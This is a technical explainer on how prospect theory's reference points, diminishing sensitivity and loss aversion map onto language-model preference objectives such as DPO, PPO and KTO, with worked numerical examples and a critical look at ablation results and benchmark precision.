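# Prospect theory in language-model fine-tuning: reference points, diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion

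## Prospect theory and preference fine-tuning: the background

Prospect theory describes how people choose between uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and extended it in 1992. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, each further dollar matters less than the one before, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have built these ideas into objectives for training language models. The best-known result is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on single responses that someone has marked as good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *KTO* (2024).

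### How people value gains and losses

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, considered it psychologically unrealistic to describe a gamble by the total wealth it might leave a person with, as decision analysts usually do. Someone considering a $20 bet on a coin toss thinks about winning or losing $20, and hardly at all about what their total savings would be afterward. The level from which people count gains and losses is called the reference point, and the dependence of value on it is called reference dependence.

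Changing the wording of a choice can move the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Of these, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 people saw the same programmes described by deaths: 400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. The reference point in the first version is 600 deaths, so every outcome is a gain or zero, while in the second it is no deaths, so every outcome is a loss or zero.

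The reversal also depends on diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less the farther it is from the reference point. The difference between winning $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between winning $1,100 and $1,200, and the same is true of losses. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. If 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths.

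Loss aversion is the third property. Most of the undergraduates in one sample refused to stake $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put the three properties into one formula, the value function. For an outcome x, measured from the reference point,

v(x) = x^α when x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α when x < 0.

The exponent α sets the curvature. Value changes linearly on each side of the reference point when α is 1, but when α is lower, the curve flattens farther from that point in both directions, giving it an S shape. The multiplier λ makes the curve steeper for losses. To estimate α and λ, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money, then fitted the formula to each student's choices separately. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median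 λ was 2.25.

With those medians, a gain of 100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and a loss of 100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. A coin toss to win or lose 100 therefore has a value of half of 57.5 minus half of 129.5, or about −36, so a person with this value function turns it down even though its average payoff is zero. To accept a possible loss of 100 on a coin toss, that person needs a possible gain of about 251, which has a value of 129.5. Because of diminishing sensitivity, a gain of 200 has a value of about 105.9, which is less than twice the value of a gain of 100.

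The figure of 251 comes from the formula, and the students themselves asked for somewhat less. When Tversky and Kahneman asked them directly, the median student wanted 202 to risk losing 100, and 280 to risk losing 150. Under the formula, the required gain is the same multiple of the loss at every stake, but the students' multiple fell from 2.44 at a stake of 25 to 1.87 at a stake of 150. So the curve is a fair but approximate summary of a small group's choices.

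*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its expected value is $60, but most people would give it up for far less. Under the median curve, the gamble's value is 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5, or about 20, which is also the value of receiving roughly $30 for certain.

These sums use the probabilities as given. Prospect theory also includes a weighting function, which describes how people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. KTO omits this function, and *Humanline* later restored it.

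### Policy, reference model and implied reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining on a large amount of text makes a model good at continuing text, which is not quite the same as answering people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives a two-sentence answer.

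Lambert divides this further training, called post-training, into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes KTO, adjusts the model to what people like, much of which is style and hard to state as a rule. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, trains the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

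Most preference methods start with two copies of the same model. Training updates the parameters θ of one copy, the policy π_θ. The other copy, the reference model π_ref, usually stays frozen and serves as an anchor.

The probability that a model gives to a whole response y for a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given everything before it. These products are tiny. If every token in a 200-token response had a probability of one half, the response would have a probability of about 6 in 10^61. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the sum in this example is about −139 nats.

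On its own a log-probability is a poor measure of anything a person would care about, since long responses always have low ones. The change since training began is more useful. The implied reward of a response is

r(x, y) = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. Suppose the 200-token response has moved from −139 under the reference model to −136 under the policy. Its implied reward is 3 nats, which means that it has become about 20 times as likely. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. A response that training has made less likely has a negative implied reward, and at the very start, when the two copies are identical, every response stands at zero.

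Ethayarajh and colleagues use this quantity, r, in place of the dollar amounts in the psychological experiments. They expect r to rise for good responses and fall for bad ones during training. The reason for calling it a "reward" comes from an older training method.

### Learning from pairs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers train a separate reward model to give each response y to a prompt x a score R(x, y) that accounts for these picks. They then train the policy to produce responses with high scores.

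Turning picks into scores takes some assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is

p(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(R(x, y_1) − R(x, y_2)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

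A policy that chases the score alone goes wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and that an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average implied reward over responses that the policy itself generates:

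KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[log (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π_θ.

The E stands for an average. For example, a prompt might have only two possible replies, each with a probability of 50% under the reference model. If training moves the policy to 90% and 10%, the implied rewards are 0.59 and −1.61 nats. The policy produces the first reply nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and is never negative, even though individual replies can have negative implied rewards.

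RLHF trains the policy to maximise the average of R(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β is a positive number that the engineers choose. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that model.

The standard tool for preference fine-tuning has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between sampling from the current policy and running several rounds of optimisation on those samples. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the policy further on the same samples does not improve the training objective.

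RLHF with PPO works, but it requires a separate reward model and constant sampling, and it can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both requirements. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the penalised task has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it up or down according to the score, and rescales so that the total is one. Z(x) does the rescaling. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it expensive even to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

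R(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The first term on the right is β times the implied reward of the best policy. So once training has reached its optimum, the implied reward is the score in other units, apart from an amount that depends on the prompt alone. This is the sense in which r is a reward. And since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the awkward Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could then fit the policy to people's picks directly, by minimising

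L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · r(x, y_w) − β · r(x, y_l))].

In the formula, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the dispreferred one (w for winner, l for loser). Subtracting the implied reward of y_l from that of y_w gives a margin in nats, which measures how much more the log-probability of y_w has risen in training than that of y_l. β converts this margin into the units of a score, so with a small β the policy has to move further from the reference model to reach the same confidence. The logistic function turns the result into the probability that a person would pick y_w. The negative logarithm is large when that probability is small, and the E averages over all the pairs in the dataset. Machine-learning researchers call this quantity a loss; this report calls it "training loss" to distinguish it from a loss of money.

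Before training, both implied rewards are zero, so the predicted probability is 50% and the training loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the winner's implied reward rises to 5 nats and the loser's falls to −5, the margin is 10 nats, the probability is 73% and the training loss is 0.31. If the winner's reward instead falls to −5 and the loser's rises to 5, the training loss is 1.31.

Each pair pushes the policy towards y_w and away from y_l, with a strength proportional to the gradient weight, σ(β · r(x, y_l) − β · r(x, y_w)). In the example, this weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 for the pair in the right order and 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order, so the pairs furthest in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

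The training loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same for a winner at −5 nats and a loser at −15 as for a winner at 5 and a loser at −5. In the first case, training has made both responses less likely, including the preferred one.

### One response, one label

People often find it easier to choose between two responses than to write a good one, and choosing doesn't require a common rating scale. But the trainer learns only which response someone preferred, not whether the responses were excellent or useless.

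Unlike a preference pair, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels a single response as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preference pairs, which is plausible for any product whose users see one answer at a time. If a log of these labels has only one response per prompt, it contains no pairs, so DPO cannot use it.

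To train KTO on existing preference data, Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly split each pair in two, counting the preferred response as desirable and the other as undesirable. This conversion is easy, but they call the assumption behind it naive. When both responses are bad, the less bad one still goes into the training set as an example to follow.

A single labelled response also can't be used directly in DPO, which subtracts the loser's implied reward from the winner's. An objective for single labels needs another standard of comparison, which in prospect theory is the reference point, z_0. Under KTO, a response counts as a gain if its implied reward is above z_0 and as a relative loss if it is below. The reference point is a level of implied reward, measured in nats, while the reference model is the frozen copy against which implied reward is calculated.

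Ethayarajh and colleagues apply prospect theory to the person who judges the text. They treat that person as valuing an output the way Tversky and Kahneman's students valued money, and they train the policy to raise that value. They do not assume that the language model is loss-averse or that KTO will make it so, and a model trained this way might accept or refuse coin tosses in any pattern. The judge may also differ from the students. The students could see the dollars at stake, but someone rating a response can't see its log-probability under two models. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge writing by a different value curve from the one estimated from monetary gambles.

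## Preference losses read as human value functions

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the value function to implied reward, measured in nats, instead of dollars. If the reference point z_0 is 1 nat, a response with an implied reward of 3 nats is a gain of 2, and a response at −1 is a relative loss of 2.

Text has no price, and implied reward is a natural replacement because of its link to the scores in RLHF. But psychologists inferred the value curve from people's choices among fixed outcomes, while engineers choose the curve in advance and let training change the outcomes. Nobody has measured how people value implied reward, which is expressed in nats. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend to generated text. They assume it does because their main aim is better training, and because they consider it intractable to measure people's biases over so many possible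 outputs.

Some older training objectives contain a value function if outcomes are measured in nats instead of dollars. Ethayarajh and colleagues call these objectives human-aware losses, or HALOs.

### The definition

An objective f is a human-aware loss if it can take the form

f(π_θ, π_ref) = E[a(x, y) · v(l(y) · r(x, y) − z_0)] + C, where z_0 = E_Q[l(y′) · r(x, y′)].

The outer average is over the feedback data. The positive normalising factor l(y) rescales the implied reward of a response, and can be the same for every response or depend on length. Dividing by length keeps long responses from getting large rewards merely because they are long. For example, an implied reward of 3 nats for a 200-token response becomes 0.015 nats per token.

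Q is a probability distribution over the responses y′ used as the standard of comparison, and z_0 is their average rescaled reward. Q may cover every response the policy could generate or put all its weight on one.

The value function v must never decrease, so a higher implied reward never has a lower value. It must also be concave above zero, which means that each further unit of gain adds no more value than the one before, so a straight line counts as concave.

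The sign a(x, y) is −1 for a response whose value should rise and +1 for one whose value should fall, because training minimises f. The constant C depends on the data but not on the policy, so it doesn't affect training.

Below the reference point, v only has to be non-decreasing. Tversky and Kahneman's curve is convex there, meaning that it flattens as losses grow. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not require this, because a minority of people in the original 1979 experiments avoided risk with losses as well as with gains. Such a person's curve is concave on both sides. Loss aversion is also optional, because some people and some situations don't show it. Leaving out the convexity requirement matters in practice because DPO would not meet it.

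### DPO as a value function

DPO minimises −log σ(β · r(x, y_w) − β · r(x, y_l)). This loss fits the definition when l(y) is β and Q puts all its weight on the dispreferred response y_l. The reference point is then β times the implied reward of y_l, the value function is log σ, the sign is −1 and C is zero. Each pair supplies one example, the preferred response, whose reward is measured relative to that of the dispreferred response.

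The value is the training loss with its sign reversed. With β = 0.1, a lead of 10 nats raises the value by 0.38 from its level at equality and a deficit of 10 nats lowers it by 0.62, so a relative loss has about 1.6 times the effect of an equal gain. This ratio is close to 1 for very small differences and about 3.7 at 30 nats. In Tversky and Kahneman's median curve, it is 2.25 at every size.

DPO's gradient weight is the slope of log σ, which rises as the deficit grows. A person with this value function would become more sensitive to further losses as their losses grew, like the cautious minority in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study and unlike the typical student. Rafailov and colleagues derived the curve from the Bradley-Terry model and maximum likelihood, so the psychological reading is an interpretation after the fact.

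### PPO's clipped objective

PPO works on single tokens. Let q be the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under an earlier copy of the policy, which serves as the reference model. Let A be the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO maximises the smaller of q · A and clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A, where clip keeps q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

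PPO's clipped objective rises in a straight line with q · A until it reaches a cap, then stays flat, so it never decreases and is concave. The cap is (1 + ε)A when the advantage is positive and (1 − ε)A when it is negative. PPO has loss aversion built in, in the sense that a large decrease in q · A changes the value more than an equal increase does. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, raising q from 1 to 1.5 lifts the value only from 1 to 1.2, while lowering q to 0.5 drops it to 0.5.

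The definition requires the horizontal axis to be an implied reward minus a reference point, and q · A is not obviously that. The natural implied reward for a token is log q, as Liu and colleagues note when they describe q as an exponentiated log-ratio. But if z = log q, the value of a token with a positive advantage is A · e^z up to the cap. With ε = 0.2, that curve is convex between 0 and 0.18 nats, where the definition requires it to be concave.

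An early version of the proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues used log q anyway. The later version assumes another policy and reference model whose implied reward, minus a reference point, equals q · A. Such distributions exist but are not unique, since one can construct them from almost any reference distribution by multiplying each token's probability by e^(q·A) and rescaling. The result need not resemble the models in training, and the cap differs from token to token because it depends on A. PPO therefore meets the algebraic definition of the family, but the construction has no obvious counterpart to a human judge. Liu and colleagues also include Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO with the same kind of clipping.

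### Objectives outside the family

In conditional supervised fine-tuning (CSFT), engineers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each training response, then supply the "good" marker when the model is in use. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with no reference model and no reference point separating gains from losses, so Ethayarajh and colleagues do not class CSFT as a human-aware loss function.

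Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) learns from pairs, and its objective has two parts:

max(0, δ − log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x)]) + λ_reg · (next-token training loss).

The calibration term raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one until they differ by δ. It uses the policy's raw log-probabilities, whereas a human-aware loss uses the change from the reference model. The other term, weighted by λ_reg, is next-token prediction on text from the reference model and has no reference point.

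*BPO* (2024) gives a version of SLiC that divides each probability by the reference model's and drops the next-token term. The value function of this version is a straight line that goes flat once the preferred response leads by enough, so this small change is enough for the calibration term to meet the definition. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups the same objectives differently, placing both DPO and SLiC in a family built from convex functions.

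### Members against non-members

To see whether membership matters, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and an offline form of PPO with CSFT and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, all on the same mixture of three feedback datasets. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answer was more helpful, harmless and concise than the target answer from supervised fine-tuning.

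The two members of the family did at least as well as the non-members at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two Llama models with 13 billion parameters or more. Only these two models, when trained with a member of the family, won at least half of their comparisons. Up to 7 billion parameters, almost all the improvement came from the earlier supervised fine-tuning, so the smaller models provide little evidence about the choice of objective. All seven models are now several generations old.

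The surprising result came from offline PPO, which used the existing dataset instead of fresh samples and needed no reward model. It gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every dispreferred one −1. Because this method never updated the reference model, Ethayarajh and colleagues widened the clipping range from the usual 0.8–1.2 to 0.25–4, so a token could become four times as likely before its value levelled off. They also added a KL penalty and a separate small network to predict future rewards.

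With these dummy rewards, offline PPO matched DPO on every model except Llama 30B. Offline PPO was sensitive to its settings and sometimes unstable, though less so than standard RLHF. Since a learned reward model had long seemed central to RLHF, Ethayarajh and colleagues took this to suggest that a good enough objective could work with only a good-or-bad signal. This partly motivated KTO.

The result for dummy rewards is more persuasive than the general claim about human biases. The comparison behind that claim had only two methods in each group, and the groups differed in much more than the shape of a value function. Both methods classed as human value functions measure the policy's probabilities against a reference model, while CSFT and the calibration part of SLiC do not. The results would look the same if the reference model, rather than the value function, were what helped. The experiment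 also used a simplified SLiC, which applied its next-token term to the fine-tuning data because fresh sampling was too slow.

The definition is also very broad. Ordinary next-token training minimises −log π_θ(y|x), which equals −r(x, y) − log π_ref(y|x). The last term stays constant in training, so it can go into C. The remaining term fits the definition if v is a straight line and the reference point is zero. Some Q always makes the reference point zero, because implied reward averages zero or more over the policy's own responses and zero or less over the reference model's, so some mixture of the two averages exactly zero. By this reading, even CSFT qualifies. Ethayarajh and colleagues clearly mean something narrower, but under their formal conditions much depends on the choice of Q.

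Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran a more even contest. They gave eight objectives the same preliminary fine-tuning and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They were not testing the human-aware family, but their results can be sorted by it. Three of the eight fit the definition fairly naturally:

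- DPO, as above.
- SimPO, which has no reference model but fits if a uniform distribution over tokens may serve as one.
- APO-Zero, which uses a logistic value function and a reference point of zero.

The other five don't obviously fit. IPO, for example, penalises the squared distance between the preferred response's lead and a target, so its implied value falls again once the lead passes the target. ORPO uses the odds of a response under the policy alone.

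On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Llama 3.1 8B models trained with the member losses had win rates of 19.0% (DPO), 21.5% (SimPO) and 17.3% (APO-Zero). Among the non-members, IPO reached 19.1%, ORPO 20.9%, and the other three between 13.5% and 15.2%. Members averaged higher than non-members, but the results divide more cleanly by how the objectives treat responses. The four that depend on the difference between two responses (DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO) all beat the four that score each response separately. The choice of method hardly mattered on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, where seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons.

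A loss can meet the definition of a human-aware loss and still give poor results. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a variant of KTO with a linear value function, which meets the definition. It averaged 29.7 over six benchmarks, compared with 39.9 for standard KTO and 35.9 for the model before training with either loss.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* says that human-aware losses cannot be called categorically better than other objectives, and it does not claim that KTO is the best of them for every purpose. The slides *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment* say there is "no one ideal loss" and give a financial-advice bot and a video-game character as examples of different settings. That seems right, since someone asking for financial advice presumably wants more caution than someone talking to a game character.

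### A use outside text

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, apply the idea to simulated robots and vehicles. Their method, PreSa, learns from short stretches of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe, and from pairwise preferences about how well the agent did its task. The implied reward adds up, over time steps, the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for each action and the reference policy's, with later steps counting for less. The reference point is the average of this sum over the dataset, and the value function is logistic. PreSa treats the safety objective as a constraint on learning from the preferences, and adjusts the balance between them during training.

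Gong and colleagues restate the general definition with the signs reversed for a quantity that training minimises, but the signs in their own safety objective are correct.

On four tasks from BulletGym, a set of simulated control problems, PreSa had an average cost of 0.29, where anything below 1 counts as safe. An adapted version of an earlier method, Safe RLHF, had a cost of 1.71 but almost twice the reward (0.53 against 0.28). In two simulated driving tasks with real human feedback, evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, against 63% for adapted Safe RLHF. The driving test used only ten trajectories per method for each of three random seeds.

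## The Kahneman-Tversky objective, step by step

DPO's value function was a by-product of its derivation, and it lacks the S shape that Tversky and Kahneman measured. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead started KTO from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function, in which a gain x is worth x^α and a loss x is worth −λ(−x)^α. They substituted r − z_0, the implied reward minus the reference point, for the amount of money, then replaced the parts that would not work in training.

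### Three replacements

Ethayarajh and colleagues first dropped the power curve because, they say, its exponent makes optimisation numerically unstable. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that the curve becomes infinitely steep at zero. The slope of x^α is α · x^(α−1), which for α = 0.88 is 0.88 at a gain of 1 nat, about 2.0 at a thousandth of a nat, about 4.6 at a millionth, and infinite at zero. Before training, every implied reward is zero, and so is the reference point, so every example would start where the slope is infinite.

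Ethayarajh and colleagues used the logistic function σ instead. Like the original curve, it is concave above the reference point and convex below, but its slope never exceeds 1/4. It equals 0.5 at the reference point instead of 0, which makes no difference to training. More importantly, it soon goes almost flat as it approaches 0 or 1. The power curve never levels off, and its slope at 100 nats is still 58% of its slope at 1 nat. KTO therefore has much stronger diminishing sensitivity than Tversky and Kahneman measured.

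Replacing the power function with a logistic one removed the exponent α, which had controlled curvature. KTO instead uses β, a positive number that multiplies the input: σ(β(r − z_0)). In the old formula, such a multiplier would only have changed the curve's height, because (βx)^α = β^α · x^α. In the logistic function, it determines how many nats it takes to reach the flat part of the curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret a larger β as describing a person who is more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses. DPO's β comes from the KL penalty in RLHF, but they expect the two parameters to have similar effects in practice.

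Finally, KTO replaces λ, which made the 1992 curve steeper below the reference point, with two multipliers, λ_D for desirable examples and λ_U for undesirable ones. This also changes the parameter's meaning, because the multiplier now depends on how someone labeled the example rather than on which side of the reference point the outcome lies.

The reference point also needed a definition. DPO compares a response with one dispreferred alternative. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written, so they set z_0 to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. (Sampling from the policy is slow, so in practice they use a rough estimate.) The full objective is

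L_KTO = E[λ_y − v(x, y)], where

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(r(x, y) − z_0)) if y is desirable, and

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β(z_0 − r(x, y))) if y is undesirable.

Here λ_y is whichever of the two weights applies, and it is there only to keep the training loss from going negative. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, puts the weights outside the value function and multiplies them by 1 − v, as an early draft of the KTO paper did, which gives the same result.

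Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the undesirable branch can also be written as λ_U − λ_U · σ(β(r − z_0)). Both labels therefore use the same S-shaped curve, flipped upside down for undesirable responses. KTO meets the definition of a human-aware loss in this way, with σ as the value function and the label determining the sign. Unequal weights fit the definition less directly because it allows only +1 and −1, but one can treat a weight of 2 as including the example twice.

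### The label decides the branch

In the 1992 formula, which line applies depends on the sign of x, whereas in KTO it depends on the response's label. A desirable response can lie below the reference point, and an undesirable one above it. These are the cases that most need correcting in training.

Some later papers misstate KTO's value function. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives it as σ(r − z_ref) when r is at or above the reference point z_ref and σ(z_ref − r) when r is below. Taken literally, this value would be lowest at the reference point and rise in both directions, and the label would affect only the weight. Training would push each response further in whichever direction it had already moved, so a good response that had become less likely would become even less likely. At the start, when every response is exactly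 at the reference point, training would make bad responses more likely along with good ones.

It looks like a slip in one formula. Jung and colleagues later set the reference point to zero and correctly describe KTO as minimising −σ(r) for the chosen response and −σ(−r) for the rejected one.

Other papers state the rule correctly. *Step-KTO* (2025), which applies the method to mathematics, labels each response by whether its final answer matches the right one. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a label of 1 or 0 for desirability. *Step-KTO* also describes the curve as risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses. This is true for desirable responses, but the curve for undesirable ones is upside down, so the description fits them only if a fall in implied reward counts as a gain.

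Papers also define the reward differently. Jung and colleagues include β in it, and so do the training logs in Hugging Face's implementation. With β = 0.1, an implied reward of 10 nats appears in those logs as 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −50 under the reference model. Its implied reward is 10 nats, so training has made it about 22,000 times as likely. Let z_0 be 4 nats, β be 0.1 and both weights be 1. The input to the curve is 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.646.

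If the response is desirable, its value is 0.646 and its training loss is 1 − 0.646 = 0.354. If it is undesirable, the input becomes −0.6, so the value is 0.354 and the training loss is 0.646.

Raising the desirable response's implied reward by one nat would lower its training loss from 0.354 to 0.332. Lowering the undesirable response's implied reward by one nat would reduce its training loss from 0.646 to 0.622. The loss changes by about 0.023 per nat in both cases, but training pushes the desirable response's reward up and the undesirable response's reward down.

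Training has made a desirable response at −10 nats much less likely, when it should have become more likely. Its input is −1.4, its value is 0.198 and its training loss is 0.802. Yet its pull is only about 0.016 per nat, weaker than that of the response at 10 nats.

### The gradient

Training adjusts the parameters θ in small steps that reduce the training loss, so the influence of an example depends on how its training loss changes with θ. Let u = β(r − z_0). For a desirable example, the training loss is λ_D(1 − σ(u)), and the chain rule splits its gradient into three parts:

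- σ(u) changes with u at the rate σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).
- u changes with r at the rate β, if z_0 stays fixed. In fact z_0 also depends on θ, but Ethayarajh and colleagues ignore this dependence when computing the gradient, because training is more stable that way.
- r changes with θ exactly as log π_θ(y|x) does, because the reference model is frozen.

Multiplying these together gives

∇L = −λ_D · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) · ∇log π_θ(y|x).

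For an undesirable example, the training loss is λ_U · σ(u), so the gradient is the same expression with λ_U in place of λ_D and a plus sign in front. The last factor, ∇log π_θ(y|x), is the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely. Training steps against the gradient, so it moves the parameters in that direction for desirable responses and in the opposite direction for undesirable ones.

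The gradient weight is everything between the sign and the last factor, λβσ(u)(1 − σ(u)). For the response at 10 nats, it is 0.1 × 0.646 × 0.354, or about 0.023, the same number as before.

The product σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is largest when both factors are one half, which happens when u = 0 and so when r = z_0. It falls away equally on both sides. Plotted against implied reward, the gradient weight is therefore a bell-shaped curve:

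- Its centre is z_0.
- Its height is λβ/4, or 0.025 with β = 0.1 and a weight of 1.
- Its width shrinks as β grows. The weight drops to half its peak at 1.76/β nats from the centre, which is about 18 nats when β is 0.1.

The area under the bell is λ for any value of β, because it equals the total rise of the S-shaped curve. The label determines the direction of the update and which λ applies.

The desirable response at −10 nats gets less weight than the response at 10 nats because the weight follows a bell curve, and the first lies 14 nats from the centre while the second lies only 6 away. At 50 nats from the centre the weight is about 0.0007, and the example is saturated, whether the response has moved the right way or the wrong way. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs furthest in the wrong order.

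The absolute sizes of λ_D and λ_U matter less than the formula suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained with RMSProp and recommend AdamW. Both optimisers divide each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so doubling both λs doubles every gradient but leaves the steps almost unchanged. The weight of one example relative to another still matters.

| Prospect theory (1992) | KTO | Part of the bell |
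|---|---|---|
| Outcome x, in money, measured from the reference point | r − z_0, in nats | Distance from the centre |
| Reference point, which wording can move | z_0, the KL divergence from the reference model | Centre |
| Exponent α, median 0.88 | β, usually 0.1 | Width and height |
| λ, median 2.25, applied to losses | λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, applied by label | Height |
| No counterpart | Desirable or undesirable label | Direction |
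| Weighting of probabilities | Omitted | None |

### The ablation experiments

Much of the evidence about the separate parts of KTO comes from one set of ablations, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part at a time and retrained the model. They started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral 7B already fine-tuned on the UltraChat conversation dataset, and trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with synthetic feedback. Standard KTO here has β = 0.1 and both weights set to 1.

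| Test | Task | Before | After standard KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many academic fields | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 39.0 | 53.5 |
| HumanEval | Writing Python code | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 46.3 | 52.6 |
| TyDi QA | Questions in several languages | 36.3 | 31.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 6.4 | 12.5 |

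The variants differ most on GSM8K and BBH. GSM8K contains over 8,000 problems, divided into a training set and a test set (*Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?*, 2025). The model gets eight worked examples, reasons step by step, and scores only if its final answer is right. BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, consists of 23 tasks chosen from a larger collection because they are difficult (*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, 2025), including evaluating Boolean expressions and judging what caused an event. For BBH, the model gets three worked examples.

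A low learning rate may have hurt KTO's results. For a fair comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained every method at DPO's default of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ when using KTO in practice. Hugging Face recommends staying at or below 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1.

### How precise the scores are

Ethayarajh and colleagues report 15 GSM8K scores for the KTO variants, the starting model and two other methods. All 15 end in .0 or .5, as every score would on a test of 200 questions, where each question is worth half a point and 53.5 means 107 right answers. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, only about one score in five would end that way by chance.

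The number 200 probably comes from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), in which the researchers behind the Tülu models randomly sampled 200 of the 1,319 questions to save time and found results similar to those from the full set. The GSM8K scores in the follow-up, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), are also multiples of half a point. The same is true of the scores in *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), where Muennighoff, Su and colleagues say they largely followed the Tülu setup. Niklas Muennighoff also co-created KTO.

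The KTO paper also gives GSM8K scores of 60.20, 57.92, 61.11 and 60.35 in a later table of recommended settings for newer models. These correspond to 794, 764, 806 and 796 correct answers out of 1,319, the number of questions in the full test. It is therefore almost certain that the later runs used the full test and that the ablations used a sample of 200.

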